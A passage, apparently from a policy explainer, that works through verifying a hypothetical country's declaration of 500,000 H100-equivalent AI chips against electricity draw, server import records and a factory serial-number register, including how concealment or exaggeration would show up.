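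Retired chips have little effect on the count while the stock is growing quickly. At 2.5-fold annual growth, chips more than five years old make up only 1% of all the compute ever delivered. If growth slowed to 1.25-fold a year and stayed there, they would make up about a third, and a register that was not corrected for retirements could greatly overstate the compute of countries that stopped buying early.

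### Checking a declaration of 500,000 H100e

Suppose a country that makes no AI chips declares 200,000 H100s and 120,000 B200s. Each B200 counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents, so the total is 500,000 H100 equivalents, about 2.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

At full load, an H100 accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts of a data centre's power and a B200 for about 2 kilowatts, including servers and cooling:

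(200,000 × 1.4 kW) + (120,000 × 2 kW) = 520 megawatts

Data centres rarely run at full load. If the declared sites average 60 to 90% of it, they should draw between 312 and 468 megawatts. Suppose the grid operator's records show an average of 390 megawatts. That fits the declaration, but it would also fit any total from 417,000 to 625,000 H100e.

Import records give a separate estimate. If H100s cost $22,000 to $30,000 each and B200s cost $33,000 to $42,000, the declared chips cost $8.4 billion to $11 billion. Complete servers cost about 38% more than their chips, so the country's server imports, minus re-exports, should total $11.5 billion to $15.2 billion. Suppose customs records show $13 billion, which is within that range.

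| Evidence | Reading | Compute it implies (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at declared sites | 390 megawatts | 417,000–625,000 |
| Net imports of servers | $13 billion | 427,000–563,000 |
| Factory register, if accurate to 2% | 320,000 serial numbers | 490,000–510,000 |

All three readings support the declaration, but without the register the country could have up to 63,000 H100e more than it declared. Running at a third of its rated speed, that much hardware could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. Electricity and import records are therefore accurate enough to estimate a country's share of world compute, but not to rule out a large undeclared training run.

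As at Horinger, the electricity estimate depends on the chip models. The same 390 megawatts would imply 540,000 to 810,000 H100e if the declared sites contained only B200s, but about 210,000 to 310,000 if they contained Huawei's chips. Inspectors would have to check the models on site before they could rely on the electricity figures.

Now suppose customs records show $20 billion of imports instead of $13 billion, while the electricity reading stays the same. The imports imply 656,000 to 867,000 H100e, at least 156,000 more than the country declared. The gap could have innocent explanations. Some servers might be in a warehouse, a dealer might have sent some abroad without the right paperwork, or customs officers might have recorded ordinary servers under the same code. The government could support each explanation with stock lists, export papers or invoices.

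If it could not, inspectors would have to look for another site. At the declared mix of chips, the missing 156,000 H100e would draw about 160 megawatts at full load. Satellites would probably find a single data centre of that size. If the chips were in many small buildings, inspectors would depend mainly on sales records and former workers.

A country might also exaggerate its count, especially if a seat required 500,000 H100e. If it declared that many but its sites drew only 200 megawatts, they could be running at most 321,000 H100e, and the other 36% would have to be idle or nonexistent. If those chips did not exist, checking ten random serial numbers from the declaration would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. Exaggeration is much easier to detect than concealment, because inspectors only have to visit the sites the country has listed.
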